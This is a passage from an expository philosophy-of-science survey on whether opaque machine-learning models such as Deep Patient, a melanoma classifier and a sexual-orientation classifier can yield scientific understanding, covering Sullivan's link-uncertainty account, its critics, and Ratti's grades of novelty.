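Sullivan accepts that scientists do not know in detail how their networks work, but she thinks they often do not need to. Her example is a program for factorials. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A *recursive* program sets the 4 aside until it has found the factorial of 3, sets the 3 aside until it has found the factorial of 2, and so on, then multiplies by 2, 3 and 4 in turn. An *iterative* program keeps a running product, which goes from 1 to 2 to 6 to 24.

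The two programs use the computer's memory differently but always give the same answer. If a climate model needs factorials, a scientist can use the model to explain a weather pattern without knowing which program it contains. Sullivan calls this kind of gap in knowledge an *implementation black box*, because the scientist knows what a step achieves but not how. The gap matters only for some questions, such as when an engineer has to check the calculation halfway through and so has a reason to choose the iterative program.

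Schelling's model contains similar gaps. It can run on a board or on a computer, in any programming language, and someone who uses it to explain segregation does not need to know where a particular coin went. If the coins move in random order, nobody can predict the final pattern, but the explanation depends only on clusters forming.

In the extreme case, a person knows only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a sealed machine takes in a board of scattered coloured dots and returns a board of clustered ones. Nobody could use it to explain segregation in terms of people's preferences, because nothing indicates that preferences play any part. Sullivan agrees that opacity prevents understanding here. A sealed machine that computes factorials is just as unhelpful to someone who has never heard of factorials, but someone who knows what they are is missing only the method. How much of a model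 people need to see therefore depends partly on what they already know.

Sullivan argues that neural networks are not at this limit. Their developers choose the data and the training method, and heatmaps, if faithful, can give them a rough idea of which features matter. In a later reply to critics, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), she says that people must know an algorithm's general goal but often don't need to know how it reaches that goal. She admits that the distinction is not simple. In a program that draws a subway map, working out which stations connect is the goal of one part but only a means for the program as a whole.

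### Three networks and their links to the world

Sullivan compares three systems published between 2016 and 2018. Newer systems have since outperformed them, but her argument depends on how the three differ, not on how well they perform.

The first example is *Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016), which trained a neural network on hospital records to summarise each patient in 500 numbers. For each of 78 diseases, it then trained a separate set of 100 decision trees to predict from these numbers who would develop the disease within a year. The predictions were tested on 76,214 other patients. Given one patient who went on to develop a disease and one who did not, the system gave the first patient the higher score about 77% of the time, averaged over the diseases. Decision trees that used the original records did so 66% of the time. For schizophrenia, the figures were 85% and 79%.

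The system did badly on some common conditions. It scored below 60% for diabetes without complications and for high blood pressure, when guessing would score 50%. Miotto and colleagues had recorded how often each patient had a laboratory test, but not the results. Doctors screen for these conditions at routine check-ups, so healthy people have the tests too, and the number of tests is of little use for prediction. Sullivan infers that deep patient relies partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, like the imaginary network that gave high risk scores to people with many blood tests.

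Deep patient can help explain how it is possible to predict many diseases with one model, or to predict schizophrenia from past records. It cannot explain why a particular patient developed schizophrenia, or why certain entries in a record are associated with the illness. Even its how-possibly explanation is more modest than that of Schelling's model, which identifies a way segregation could arise. Deep patient shows that prediction is possible but does not identify a way schizophrenia could arise.

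For the second system, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, used 129,450 images covering 2,032 skin diseases. They compared their network with at least 21 dermatologists on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The dermatologists were asked whether they would order a biopsy or treatment, or reassure the patient. The network did as well as the dermatologists, and better than their average.

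Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is a guide to melanoma, and they use appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. It may also reveal new visual signs of melanoma for researchers to investigate. Because the training images showed mainly white skin, this understanding does not extend to patients with darker skin. The network also does not explain why melanoma develops.

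The third system predicts sexual orientation from photographs. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang used dating-site photographs of white Americans who described themselves as gay or straight. Given five images each of one gay and one straight person, the system correctly identified the gay person in 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women.

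These figures do not mean that the system classifies 91% of men correctly. Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. The 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 gay men and 53 straight men. Someone who labelled all 1,000 men as straight would classify 93% of them correctly.

According to Sullivan, the researchers also wanted to support the prenatal hormone theory, which says that hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. She objects that the system relied partly on grooming and on the conventions of dating photographs. Kosinski and Wang report that straight men and lesbians were more likely to wear baseball caps, which has nothing to do with hormones in the womb. The system also treats sexual orientation as fixed and as having only two values, and Sullivan cites earlier research that counts against the theory.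 The system does not help explain why people differ in orientation. It may help explain how software can guess the orientation people report, although some critics doubt even this.

In a later note, Kosinski and Wang deny that they designed the study to investigate the origins of sexual orientation. They say that its agreement with the hormone theory is evidence for their classifier, not for the theory. If so, Sullivan is criticising a use of the system that its creators reject, but her point about the missing evidence still holds. Kosinski and Wang also report that two research teams have replicated their result. Replication gives more reason to believe that such predictions are possible, but it doesn't make the link to hormones any more certain.

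### The argument from equal opacity

Sullivan's comparison resembles a controlled experiment, in which one factor stays the same while another changes:

1. The three networks are equally opaque.
2. They give different amounts of understanding of their target phenomena.
3. A factor that is the same in all three cases cannot account for this difference.
4. The networks with more evidence linking them to their target phenomena give more understanding.
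5. Therefore, the difference in understanding comes from link uncertainty and not from opacity.

The first premise is doubtful. Sullivan originally wrote that the three systems had the same level of black boxing, but in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) she claims only "similar amounts of model opacity". Nobody has measured these amounts, and the systems differ in design. The melanoma classifier is a single network that goes from pixels to diagnosis. Deep patient passes a network's output to thousands of decision trees, and the third system passes the output of existing face-recognition software to a separate classifier.

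The researchers also knew different things about their systems. Esteva and colleagues had heatmaps in which the most influential pixels lay mainly on the diseased skin. Kosinski and Wang had compared the average of the faces their system rated most likely to be gay with the average of those it rated most likely to be straight. Miotto and colleagues left the question of which rules had improved their predictions to future work. If opacity is a lack of knowledge, their system, Deep Patient, was probably the most opaque of the three to its creators.

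In Sullivan's comparison, the sexual-orientation system gave the least understanding. If opacity explained the difference, Deep Patient should have given the least. People knew more about what the sexual-orientation system responded to, and this knowledge gave them reason to doubt that the system revealed anything about hormones.

Another difficulty is that the questions differ. People ask the melanoma classifier which moles look cancerous, but they ask the other two systems about causes. If they asked the classifier what causes melanoma, it would do no better than deep patient. Sullivan can reply that a link always connects a model to a particular target, so the same classifier can have a strong link for one question and a weak link for another. This is consistent with her account, but the comparison then varies the question as well as the strength of the link.

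Even if all the premises were true, they would not show that opacity never matters. Two plants that get the same amount of water and different amounts of light will grow differently, but this doesn't show that plants don't need water. To test whether opacity matters, one would have to keep the evidence the same and vary the opacity.

A case from *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022) comes close to such a test. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. A rule-based model trained on the same data was easier to read, and it predicted a very low risk of death for people with asthma. Their risk was low because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The data showed how patients fared with hospital treatment, not how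 they would fare at home. The researchers concluded that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network.

Both models were poorly linked to the question of whom to send home, but people could see the fault only in the readable one. Transparency can therefore help people discover that a link is missing. Sullivan's position allows for this. She says that missing evidence is what *primarily* prevents understanding, and in her reply to critics she adds that knowing which features a model relies on matters for reducing link uncertainty.

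### What reduces link uncertainty

The evidence people need depends on their question and on the standards of the relevant science. If they want to know only whether a correlation is real, they can check whether other models find it too. If they want to know about causes, they need research outside the model. For the deep patient model, Sullivan suggests further statistical models, clinical trials and longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time.

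Suppose that Deep Patient's predictions of schizophrenia depended on earlier records of sleep problems. If models trained at other hospitals also relied on records of sleep problems, the pattern would probably not be specific to Mount Sinai's data. A longitudinal study could show whether sleep problems start before the illness or whether doctors only record them once they suspect schizophrenia. A trial could test whether treating sleep problems makes schizophrenia less likely. Each of these studies would rule out a different mistake that a higher test score for Deep Patient would leave open.

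For models of mathematical or structural relationships, the link may have to come from something other than empirical evidence. Sullivan leaves open what that would be.

### Three worries

Some networks, such as one that reads handwritten digits, may be useful only for prediction and answer no explanatory question. Sullivan accepts this possibility but says it has nothing to do with opacity. A digit reader that everyone understood might explain just as little about the world.

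Sullivan argues that a model can still add to our understanding once researchers have enough evidence. Even after they have confirmed that people have the preferences Schelling's model assumes, the model is useful because it shows why a population with those preferences is likely to become segregated. She adds that even if models are only temporary tools, a closer look inside them need not improve our understanding of the world.

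The reply works better for Schelling's model than for deep patient. Schelling's model shows how mild preferences produce sharp segregation, which a survey of preferences doesn't. But if a trial showed that treating sleep problems prevented some cases of schizophrenia, physicians could understand this from the trial alone. Sullivan suggests they could still use deep patient, together with the evidence, to explain a patient's risk factors. She has since argued, with Insa Lawler, that models often *induce* explanations rather than being explanations. On this view, deep patient would have contributed by leading researchers to a hypothesis they might otherwise have missed.

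Sullivan also worries that mistakes can do harm. A wrong diagnosis can injure a patient, and both Schelling's model and face-recognition systems can reinforce stereotypes. In her original paper, she only raises the question of how such risks affect understanding. She tries to answer it in her two later papers on values.

### How values change the problem

Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Many argue that people should demand more evidence for a hypothesis when a mistake about it would be more harmful. Sullivan argues that when the stakes are higher, people who use an opaque model need more evidence for the model's link to the world (which she calls the external problem) and more knowledge of how the model reaches its outputs (the internal problem).

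The external problem starts with the data. In a study of racial bias in US police stops, the records gave each driver's race as the officer had perceived it. The researchers suggested that having a third party judge race from the driving licence photograph might reduce errors. A false finding of no bias could prevent reforms. Sullivan adds that deciding which racial label is correct involves social and political judgements as well as scientific ones.

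Values also affect how much evidence is enough. People have used the idea that faces reveal character to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people suffer discrimination worldwide. Sullivan therefore thinks a theory connecting faces with sexual orientation needs more evidence than a competing theory without such a history.

The kind of explanation people need can also vary. Sullivan compares COMPAS, the risk score used by courts, with HRisk+, an imaginary medical model that predicts cancer. She supposes that both are opaque and use a person's zip code. Living in a certain area raises the chance of arrest because of how the police work there, and raises the chance of cancer because of old toxic waste. A doctor can reasonably offer someone extra screening because people in that area have more cancer. But if a judge refused parole because people in that area commit more crimes, that explanation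 would not be acceptable, since the prisoner could object that the decision should depend on what he himself is likely to do.

Sullivan's most ambitious claim is that the stakes help determine whether someone understands at all. Zoe and Thijs use the same website to look for a flat, and both read that it recommends flats to "users like you". Zoe needs a flat urgently and knows that such systems can discriminate by nationality. Thijs has at least six months to find one and no such concern. Sullivan holds that to count as understanding her recommendations, Zoe must be able to answer more questions than Thijs about how the system would have behaved in other circumstances.

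This example is inconclusive because Zoe and Thijs differ in more than their stakes. Zoe wants to know whether her nationality affected the results, and Thijs has not asked that. One could also say that they understand the system equally badly and that only Zoe has an urgent reason to care. Sullivan's claim about evidence is easier to accept, since people can agree on how strong the evidence for a link is and still need more before relying on a model whose mistakes would be serious.

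The internal problem makes opacity relevant again. Sullivan reports that heatmaps for the sexual-orientation system highlighted make-up and hairstyles, although the researchers were interested mainly in the shape of the face. Without some knowledge of what the system responded to, people could have attributed its accuracy to the wrong features. She concedes that most, and perhaps all, methods for interpreting networks can mislead to some degree. She thinks people can still use networks to understand some low-stakes phenomena, but that this flaw can prevent them from doing so when a mistake would have serious social consequences.

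## Deciding how much of the model must be understood

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart divide Sullivan's position into two claims. The first is that people can understand a phenomenon through a model only if the model is suitably linked to it. The second is that people do not need to understand the model itself any better than they do now. Räz and Beisbart dispute only the second, arguing that current knowledge of networks is not enough. Other critics ask which parts of a model people need to know, or whether "missing link" accurately describes what scientists lack.

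### Whether a network is like a factorial program

Sullivan argued that a scientist who knows what a factorial is can use a program that computes factorials without knowing its method. Räz and Beisbart reply that users of a neural network lack more than its method. Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ such images, and the standard dataset gives the correct answer for only 70,000 of them. A short rule fixes the factorial of every whole number, but nobody has a rule that determines which digit, if any, each image shows, or a short description of the function the network has learned. Schelling's model differs from networks in the same way, because Schelling chose the rule for moving the coins, whereas training produces a network's rules.

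Sullivan can answer that people still know the network's task, which is to read digits. That is enough for someone who only wants the digits. But someone who hopes to learn about schizophrenia from Deep Patient needs to know which entries in the records matter, and they can't learn that from knowing the model's task.

In their chapter "Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context", Michael Tamir and Elay Shech look for a boundary between details that matter and details that don't. A subway map has to show which stations connect, for example, but the colour of its ink is irrelevant. They think much of what people don't know about a network's function is less trivial than ink colour, though it can also be irrelevant in some contexts. If several explanation methods pick out the same features as most important, for instance, people need to know less about how the network reaches its estimates.

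Sullivan agrees that the programming language makes no difference to a physician who uses a model to study a disease, but denies that any detail is relevant or irrelevant in itself. The language may matter to someone who studies how models fail in use, because some languages prevent certain errors while a program runs. The two sides are close here, since both hold that what must be known depends on the question. Neither gives a rule for deciding in advance which details a question requires.

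### Success that nobody can explain

Räz and Beisbart also argue from the fact that nobody can fully explain why networks do well on new data. When researchers randomly shuffled the labels in image datasets, networks still memorised them. This suggests that networks could have memorised the original labels too, but networks trained on the original labels learned something more general.

If scientists don't know why a network succeeds, they can't rule out that it relies on a correlation unrelated to the phenomenon's causes. Such a network may predict well, but it does not provide a how-actually explanation.

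A defender of Sullivan could say that a misleading correlation is a fault in the link between the model and the world, and so is a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them for any input, means learning about the network itself. They conclude that knowledge of the network and knowledge of the link depend on each other. Knowing more about a network can expose a bad link, and people who establish a good link usually learn something about the network. This is their best argument, because Sullivan's position requires that people can establish the link without examining most of the network.

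Their remedy is less convincing. They hope for mathematical proofs that limit a network's error on new cases, and think a network with such a guarantee would probably not rely on misleading correlations. But these proofs depend on assumptions about where the new cases come from. If friendly tanks always appeared in sunshine, a network that recognised sunshine could meet the guarantee. To find the fault, someone would have to learn what this particular network responds to.

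Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can give people *objectual* understanding, which means grasping how the things in some domain are connected, even if only statistically. If Deep Patient revealed that sleep problems often precede schizophrenia, physicians would understand the illness a little better in this sense, without being able to explain it. Räz and Beisbart say Sullivan's claim is plausible for objectual understanding but false for explanatory understanding, which was her main interest.

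### How a network learns and what it has learned

Florian Boge distinguishes *how-opacity*, which concerns how training changes a network's function in response to data, from *what-opacity*, which concerns what the network has learned. An engineer could follow every change to the weights of a small network and still not know what those weights reflect about the world.

Boge regards what-opacity as peculiar to deep learning. In a weather simulation, a variable stands for air pressure because a programmer gave it that meaning. Nobody assigns meaning to a network's weights, and Boge argues that they lack content about the target phenomenon. People can therefore use a network to make discoveries they can't explain, and Boge expects the gap between discovery and explanation to become wider than ever.

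In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan replies that the model's internal parts need not mean anything individually. People only need to translate facts about the whole model into claims about the world. For the melanoma classifier, this takes two steps. An explanation method first turns the weights into features that people recognise, such as differences in pigment. Someone then translates the finding that these features decided the classification into a claim about moles, for instance that differences in pigment may indicate melanoma.

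Tamir and Shech object that the researchers resized the classifier's training images to 299 by 299 pixels, so the data no longer resemble a mole as it appears on skin. Sullivan answers that resizing does no harm if people can allow for it when they translate. But she concedes that for some models nobody may know the right translation, and that opacity might then start to matter. This concession brings her close to Boge, since someone who lacks the translation does not know what the network has learned about the world.

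Boge's claim that the weights lack content goes further than the evidence. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), replies that a network's internal variables may contain explanatory information about the target even if people usually describe them only as artificial neurons. Researchers have found features for final digits in a language model, which supports Beisbart's reply because nobody had assigned those features a meaning before training.

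Beisbart also sets out what scientists would need in order to explain an event with a network that predicts it. One can write any prediction as an argument:

1. The input describes the target correctly.
2. The target behaves as the network's function implies.
3. Therefore, the output describes the target correctly.

For this argument to be an explanation, the second premise has to break down into laws, causes, a mechanism or a pattern that unifies many phenomena. Conventional weather simulations meet this condition because programmers build the equations of fluid flow into them. Researchers have trained networks on past weather with almost no meteorological theory, and some of these networks predict better than conventional simulations. Such a network may contain an explanation, but people can't tell just by training and running it. They might trust that it contains one, as someone may trust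 that a friend knows the address of a party without knowing it themselves. But on Beisbart's account, they have understanding only if they also have good reasons for accepting the explanation and can draw conclusions from it.

One network seems to be an exception, because researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. They trained it on the orbits of the planets, then searched for a formula that matched its internal calculations. But they could recognise the explanation inside the network because they had supplied most of it, which Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out". They had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and had decided in advance which of its parts represented forces.

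### Whether better predictions cost explanations

In *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, López-Rubio and Ratti argue that the problem gets worse as predictions improve. Molecular biologists explain a phenomenon by describing how molecules interact to produce it. Such a description resembles a recipe, and biologists can test it by following it to alter an experimental system. To do this, they have to know which molecule to stimulate or block and what should happen next.

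López-Rubio and Ratti hold that a model must be intelligible to explain anything, and that a model with too many components is not, because nobody can work out how they all act on each other. Machine-learning models predict best when they are large and have a lot of data, but a human mind cannot follow such models. López-Rubio and Ratti find this conflict between prediction and intelligibility in 43 publications of the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large project that combined molecular biology with machine learning. They conclude that biologists who want the best predictive performance "cannot even in principle elaborate fully-fledged mechanistic explanations". *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* quotes this statement as an example of the worry about complex models.

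López-Rubio and Ratti disagree with Erasmus and colleagues partly over what the word "explanation" means. Erasmus and colleagues count a complete description of a mechanism as an explanation even if nobody can follow it, and López-Rubio and Ratti do not. Both groups would say that a biologist can't use a list of a million interactions to plan an experiment.

The claim that better prediction means less understanding is more than a matter of wording, and it holds better for a single model than for a whole field. Biologists could use a large network to find five genes, among thousands, that strongly affect its predictions, and then study those five in the laboratory. The small model they build afterwards may explain how the genes act, while the large one still predicts better. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, likewise deny a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding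 in neuroscience, although they accept that the networks neuroscientists use are hard to understand.

### Suggesting a claim and justifying it

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists didn't need to know how the daydream arose, because they tested the structure by other means. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which people search for an idea, from the context of justification, in which they assess it.

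*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction to networks. Philosophers are pessimistic about opaque models while scientists report breakthroughs with them, and Duede thinks the two groups differ because philosophers have not examined how scientists use the models. Opacity is harmless when scientists use a network only to decide where to look, since later work provides the justification, but it matters when the network's output itself has to justify a claim.

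Beisbart discusses a climate study that falls on the justification side. The researchers trained a machine-learning model made of decision trees on monthly temperatures and on the factors that change how much energy the atmosphere receives. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included the human contribution to those factors, but not when they left it out. One can infer from this that human activity caused at least part of the warming, but only if the model responds to these factors as the real climate does. The inference therefore needs evidence about the model, whereas chemists needed no evidence about Kekulé's daydream.

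Opacity can also cause problems in discovery. A laboratory that can test only ten of a thousand molecules needs some reason to trust the network's selection, and a long record of good suggestions may provide one. Without such a record, it would help to know whether the selection reflects the molecules' chemistry or a quirk in the data.

### Toy models and phenomenological models

Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan compares networks with the wrong kind of scientific model. Sullivan treats them as toy models like Schelling's, which are highly simplified and leave out much of what happens in the world. Networks are complex, but she thinks they distort reality in similar ways. For example, the simplest type of network starts by treating its inputs as independent, although the symptoms of a disease often influence each other. She also thinks that networks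 and toy models both provide only how-possibly explanations until outside evidence connects them to their targets.

Jensen replies that Sullivan overstates the part networks play in explanation, and so leads people to expect too much from them. Deep patient supports this reply because, unlike Schelling's model, it does not show how its target phenomenon could arise. Sullivan says that deep patient helps explain how it is possible to predict many diseases, but Räz and Beisbart similarly object that this concerns predictive modelling, not the diseases.

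Jensen proposes to treat networks as *phenomenological models* instead. These have good support from data and describe how observable quantities depend on each other, but they leave open what produces the dependence. Physics has a well-known case. In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths, in nanometres, of the visible light that hydrogen gives off:

λ = 364.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, the formula gives wavelengths of 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres, which match hydrogen's four visible lines to the nearest nanometre. Anyone with a spectroscope could confirm the link between the formula and hydrogen, but nobody knew why the wavelengths should depend on squares of whole numbers. In 1913, Niels Bohr derived the formula from a model of the atom in which an electron can have only certain energies and gives off light when it drops from a higher energy to a lower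 one.

Physicists before Bohr had strong evidence for the formula but knew of no mechanism behind it. Jensen thinks scientists who use networks are in the same position. Networks reveal *informational dependencies*, meaning that knowing some facts helps to predict others, but scientists don't know which causal mechanisms are responsible for these dependencies. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty* and argues that it, rather than link uncertainty, prevents a deeper understanding of the phenomenon.

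The table applies the distinction to Sullivan's own examples.

| | Schelling's model | Deep patient |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed mechanism | people move when too few neighbours are like them | none |
| Evidence from the target when first published | almost none | predictions tested on 76,214 patients |
| What researchers still had to find out | whether people in real cities behave this way | why certain records and the illness go together |

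Sullivan has a good answer to part of this. The link a model needs depends on the question, so deep patient's test results are not the right evidence for someone asking what causes schizophrenia. The studies Sullivan recommends, such as clinical trials, are also the ones that would uncover a mechanism. To this extent, "mechanism uncertainty" is a more precise name for one kind of link uncertainty.

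The two accounts differ in the role they give the model once there is evidence. Evidence about people's preferences would let Schelling's model explain segregation in real cities, because the model already contains the mechanism. A trial on sleep problems would supply its own explanation of schizophrenia, which deep patient would at most have prompted. Similarly, Bohr's model, not Balmer's formula, explains the light from hydrogen. Jensen's comparison fits this difference better than Sullivan's, and Sullivan later concedes much of this by holding that models often induce explanations.

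Tamir and Shech had already proposed something similar. They suggest that a machine-learning model helps people understand the relationships between features in the data, and that it is inappropriate to expect a causal explanation as well. Sullivan objects that scientists use relationships in data to learn about the world. This objection applies less to Jensen's version, because a phenomenological model is still about the phenomenon. Balmer's formula, for example, describes hydrogen and not just a table of measurements. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine-learning models with phenomenological ones, but to find out how far the theories of a scientific field shape the models its scientists train.

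Balmer's formula is short, so physicists could see exactly which regularity a theory of the atom had to reproduce. Nobody can read such a regularity off deep patient's weights, which limits the comparison. Researchers have to know which dependency the network has found before they can look for the mechanism behind it, so Räz and Beisbart's demand for a better understanding of networks applies on Jensen's account too.

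Yet the formula also shows that understanding a model completely is not enough to explain the phenomenon it describes. For 28 years physicists could follow every step of the formula without learning why hydrogen gives off those colours. Oh and Jin (2026) make the general argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Researchers establish that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model works in the way the phenomenon does, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model can't show by itself how the phenomenon comes about.

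Oh and Jin say this requires premises from elsewhere, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon. They add that even a how-possibly claim needs some outside support, because a faithful explanation doesn't distinguish features that matter in the world from accidents of the training data. This is stricter than Duede's view of discovery, though scientists who know their field will often already have that support. Oh and Jin leave open how much outside support is enough.

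### One pneumonia model, several verdicts

Sullivan discusses the pneumonia models from the 1990s, as do Räz and Beisbart. One of these models rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Another, a neural network, had probably learned the same pattern. Suppose that a hospital has only the neural network and wants to know which patients it can safely send home.

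| Account | What the hospital lacks | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | a link between the records, which describe treated patients, and patients at home | evidence about patients who did not get intensive care |
| Räz and Beisbart | knowledge of the features the network uses | finding out that the network lowers the risk score for asthma |
| Jensen | knowledge of what connects asthma with survival in the records | finding out that asthma patients went to intensive care |

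Jensen's entries apply the general account to this case. Under Duede's distinction, the network's low scores could be a reason to investigate asthma but could not justify sending anyone home.

Sullivan and Jensen differ here mostly in wording. Whether we classify the fact about intensive care under the link or the mechanism makes no difference to the patients. Both accounts imply that the hospital shouldn't rely on the network yet, and that fact would expose the problem on either account.

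Now suppose that the hospital learns about intensive care from its doctors, and nobody examines the network. On Sullivan's account, the network and this evidence can together help people understand why so few asthma patients died. Räz and Beisbart would object that nobody knows whether the network uses asthma at all, so any explanation comes from the doctors alone. On Jensen's account, the network at most describes a regularity that intensive care explains.

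Räz and Beisbart have the better case on this point, since the doctors' explanation would be just as good if the network had never existed. But that explanation is enough for physicians who only want to know why the asthma patients survived. The hospital has to examine the network itself if it wants to keep using it, because patients with other serious illnesses may also have received extra care, and their risk scores may be too low for the same reason.

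## Judging whether a prediction is new: Ratti's three grades

Whether a prediction is new depends on what people in the field already know. In the pneumonia records, the link between asthma and survival could have seemed like a discovery until someone asked a doctor who knew the reason for it. Ratti therefore gives no general verdict on machine learning and judges its outputs against the theory of molecular biology.

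### Theory as models and as concepts

Molecular biologists build their descriptions of mechanisms from accepted parts, which the philosopher Lindley Darden calls the *store of the field*. Termine and colleagues, including Ratti, give examples from cell biology: molecules such as DNA and RNA, activities such as phosphorylation (attaching a phosphate group to a molecule), and ready-made modules such as ribosomes, which make proteins.

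A model of a mechanism explains a phenomenon, but biologists also need the store to say what the phenomenon is. Someone who describes a stretch of DNA as a gene has used a concept from the store before explaining anything.

Ratti's grades of novelty depend on which part of this theory would have to change. The philosopher Heather Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, sets them out before criticising them:

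- *N1*: the output suggests a new member for an existing family of biological models, which extends the theory in a new direction.
- *N2*: the output suggests that biologists need to modify the family, for instance by changing a mechanism.
- *N3*: the output changes the concepts with which biologists describe phenomena.

*Mantis-ml* describes a system that could produce N1. It ranks genes by how likely they are to be involved in a disease, so that laboratories know which ones to test first. Suppose it ranks a gene highly for chronic kidney disease, and experiments show that this gene damages the kidney in the same way as genes biologists already know about. Biologists then have one more model of a familiar kind. The system's developers say it works best for genes of this sort and might not give a high rank to a gene that causes disease through an entirely unexpected mechanism.

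In a hypothetical example of N2, a certain protein switches genes on according to every model of it. A network trained on measurements of gene activity predicts that the protein switches genes off whenever a second protein binds nearby. If experiments confirmed this, biologists would have to revise the whole family of models, but they would not need a new concept, since they already know of proteins that switch genes off.

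In 1977, biologists made a change on the scale of N3 without machine learning. They had thought of a gene as one unbroken stretch of DNA. Then they paired RNA from a virus with the DNA it was copied from and, under an electron microscope, saw loops of DNA that had no counterpart in the RNA. Infected cells had cut those parts out of the RNA copy. Biologists later called the discarded parts introns and the remaining ones exons, and they no longer assumed that a gene had to be unbroken. The same discovery added a step to models of how cells make proteins, so a finding can belong to both N2 and N3.

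### Why Ratti expects only N1

Ratti's argument covers the two main ways of training a model and then the way biologists treat its results:

1. In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples, and people need existing concepts to label them.
2. In unsupervised learning, a model groups unlabelled examples, but people need existing concepts to interpret the groups.
3. Machine learning therefore cannot change the concepts of molecular biology, so N3 is impossible.
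4. When an output is unexpected, biologists use existing theory to judge whether it is reliable.
5. An output that calls for a change to accepted mechanisms is therefore unlikely to persuade them, so N2 is possible in principle but does not occur in practice.
6. This leaves N1, along with outputs that only identify more instances of what biologists already know.

In *Phronesis and Automated Science*, Ratti describes a typical supervised task. Engineers give an algorithm many DNA sequences that biologists have identified as transcription start sites, the places where a cell begins to copy a gene. The trained model then searches a whole genome for more. It may find thousands that nobody had located, but they are all of a known kind. Ratti calls this use of machine learning "pervaded by non-novelty".

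An unsupervised model might instead sort sequences into five groups. As Ratti puts it, the labels of such groups are empty until someone connects them with biology. Several ways of doing this may be reasonable, depending on what the biologists want to find out.

The way engineers score models gives some support to the claim about reliability. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 known enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes. A cautious model flags 500 stretches, of which 450 are known enhancers. Its precision, the share of flagged stretches that are correct, is 90%, but its sensitivity, the share of known enhancers it finds, is only 45%. A less cautious model flags 2,000 stretches, of which 800 are known enhancers, so its precision is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. Ratti uses this trade-off to show that people have to decide which errors matter more. Scoring against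 existing knowledge can also hide a discovery, because if one of the cautious model's 50 apparent mistakes is an enhancer of an unknown type, it still counts as an error.

Biologists also have good reason to distrust surprising predictions, because a network may have used a shortcut, as the tank network did with the weather. Someone who sees only the predictions can mistake a shortcut for a discovery. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a network that classifies scans as showing cancer because of non-medical information accidentally left in the images.

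N1 can still be valuable. Ratti thinks that machine learning can search the hypotheses implied by a theory more systematically than people do, and so help them overcome their biases. For example, biologists may keep returning to genes they have studied before, whereas a ranking system applies the same procedure to every gene. This advantage shrinks if most of the system's training data come from the familiar genes.

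### What a label leaves open

Champion thinks that Ratti and Boge, who doubts that scientists can understand what deep networks discover, both rely on a form of argument she calls the *Concept-free Design Argument*. Its first premise is that strong novelty is a change in how scientists conceptualise phenomena. Its second is that a model leads to little such change if its designers used existing concepts of those phenomena. The conclusion is that designers who use such concepts limit how new the results can be. Champion accepts that conceptual change is one important kind of novelty, though she thinks there are others, and she rejects the second premise.

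Her main reply is that we can label something without being able to explain it. In 2018, researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. The labels recorded only whether a place had an aftershock. Given one place with an aftershock and one without, the network gave the place with the aftershock a higher score about 85% of the time, compared with 58% for existing theory. The researchers then found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all of the pattern in the network's predictions. Researchers already knew how to recognise an aftershock, but they lacked an account of how aftershocks depend on the main earthquake, and the labels did not already contain one.

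The case shows that a supervised model can give scientists a reason to revise a theory. It does not show a change of concepts, because physicists already had the three quantities, so in Ratti's terms it resembles N2 more than N3. Ratti expects his conclusion to extend to other sciences that describe mechanisms qualitatively, but seismology, with its mathematical theory of stress in rocks, may not be one of them. Champion doubts that this difference matters, since engineers design most learning algorithms and explanation methods for use in any field.

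The reply does apply to genomics. Labelling a transcription start site doesn't explain why the cell starts copying there. A model might recognise these sites by a pattern in the DNA that no biologist has noticed. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes how researchers look for such patterns. They assume the model has found something real, then examine its weights or extract rules from it to form hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. Ratti is right that the model's outputs are more start sites, but biologists can learn something from the model that isn't in its outputs.

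Labels also differ in how much theory they contain. Champion points out that some only record an outcome. Ratti describes two ways to study nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around. Engineers can train a model either to classify regions as free of nucleosomes or to predict a measured value for every position. If the model predicts measurements, biologists can decide afterwards where one region ends and another begins, but they still need to know what the instrument measures.

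### Assumptions built into the model

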